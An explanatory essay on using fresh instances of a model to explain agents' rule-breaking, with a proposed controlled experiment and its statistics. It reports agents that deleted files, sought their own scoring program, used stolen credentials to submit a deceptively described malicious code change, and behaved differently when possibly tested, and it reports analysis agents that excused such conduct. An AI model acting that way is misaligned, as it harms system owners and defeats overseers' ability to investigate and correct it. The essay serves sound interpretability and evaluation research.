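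Rerunning the agent with different folder names can test whether the name affected its behavior. If the agent deletes the file in 12 of 30 runs when the folder is called "sandbox" and in 1 of 30 when it is called "finance", the name mattered. The agent may have believed it was in a test, or it may have learned to be less careful around the word "sandbox", and the reruns don't distinguish these possibilities.

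A similar dispute arose in the LessWrong discussion of *Why did my model do that* over whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, acted deliberately in a test or was confused about its instructions. When o3 graded its own transcripts, it stated that no one would believe it had been confused. A critic objects that the o3 doing the grading may not think what the original o3 thought while it was acting, and suggests imagining that o3 received a different model's transcript instead. If o3 gave the same verdict there, the verdict would come from reading the text and not from knowledge of itself.

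### Published cases

The o3 grading is a rare published example of a fresh instance judging transcripts of its own model. Evaluators have more often questioned the model in the same conversation. In 2024, for example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, asked models follow-up questions about what they had just done in its test scenarios. Unlike a fresh instance, a model questioned this way still has its original context.

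METR lists no agent among those it questioned about the Hugging Face incident. Its investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and otherwise worked from the transcripts and from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They inferred motives from the reasoning the agents wrote at the time. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour, 97 showed an interest in the program that would score them, though METR had no time to check these classifications carefully.

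METR did give most of the transcript reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. In those cases, fresh instances were analyzing their own model's conduct. METR found that the analysis agents would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent in the transcript.

In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might even have made the behavior sound too worrying, because the other agents had approved the change and the owner might have too. METR saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but says it couldn't have ruled out deliberate deception.

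These errors are a warning about using models as investigators. They aren't evidence that Sol favored itself, because most of the transcripts came from the other model, and no outside model read the same material for comparison. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human could have read so much in six days.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to have more access in future cases, so that they can run the models involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations and see complete transcripts. They could then test any explanation for an agent's conduct, whoever proposed it.

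### A controlled comparison

Researchers could measure what a fresh instance of the same model adds by having two models read the same logs. Suppose models A and B have each produced 200 logs in which an agent broke an instruction. For each log, the researchers prepare two edits, such as removing a line from the README and repeating the user's instruction. Both models read all the logs and predict which edit would reduce violations more, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. The researchers find the correct answer by rerunning the agent with each edit, and they keep only logs where one edit clearly works better.

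Both models read both sets of logs. With acc(X, Y) as reader X's accuracy on Y's logs, the advantage of reading one's own model's logs is

D = ½ × [(acc(A, A) − acc(B, A)) + (acc(B, B) − acc(A, B))]

If A is simply the better reader by five points on every log, the terms in parentheses are +5 and −5, and D is zero. Further conditions separate the influence of authorship from the influence of labels:

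| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Tell A that B's logs are its own, and that its own are B's | Whether stated authorship alters the explanation |
| Put each log in a user message, then rebuild it in assistant turns | Whether the assistant label alters the explanation |
| Ask "Why did you do this?", then "Why did the agent do this?" | Whether the wording makes the reader defend the act or disown it |
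| Give both readers the saved reasoning, then give it to neither | How much of the accuracy comes from text that ordinary logs lack |

The forced choice between two edits matters because a vague explanation fits almost any result. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) sorted the reasons that models gave for their decisions into categories. Expected value covered 92 to 100 percent of the reasons at the first stage, so the category couldn't distinguish models that behaved differently. When the researchers changed the situation to test the reasons, some factors that substantially changed the models' decisions did not appear in their explanations.

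Karvonen and colleagues offer a stricter standard for these explanations. The reports they used as training targets describe the behavior and how often it occurs. They also list the causes that survived testing, each with the edit that supports it, and the causes that failed. The report on the randomNum mistake is in the first person: "about 87% of the time I incorrectly summarize the output range". A fresh instance could not learn that rate from reading one transcript, so any similar figure it gives in an interview is either a guess or a report of its dispositions.

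Suppose the fresh instances of model A get 62 percent of A's 200 logs right, and model B gets 60 percent right on a separate 200 of A's logs. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.049

The gap is 2 points with a standard error of about 5, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −8 to +12 points. This is consistent with the fresh instance having a useful advantage, no advantage, or a disadvantage. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points, the researchers would need roughly 9,300 logs for each reader.

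Giving both readers the same logs makes the test more sensitive, because logs that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the comparison. Suppose the readers disagree on 20 of 200 shared logs, with the fresh instance right on 12 and the outsider right on 8. The gap is again 2 points, but the standard error is now about 2.2 points. 200 logs are still too few to establish an advantage, but about 2,000 would be enough if the readers kept disagreeing on a tenth of them.

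Testing 2,000 logs takes 180,000 agent runs, because each log needs 30 runs for the original and 30 for each of the two edits. The researchers then know from the reruns which edit matters in each log, so they don't need the models' explanations for these logs. But they can use the results to estimate how far to trust such explanations when nobody can rerun the agent, for instance because the folder or the original model no longer exists.
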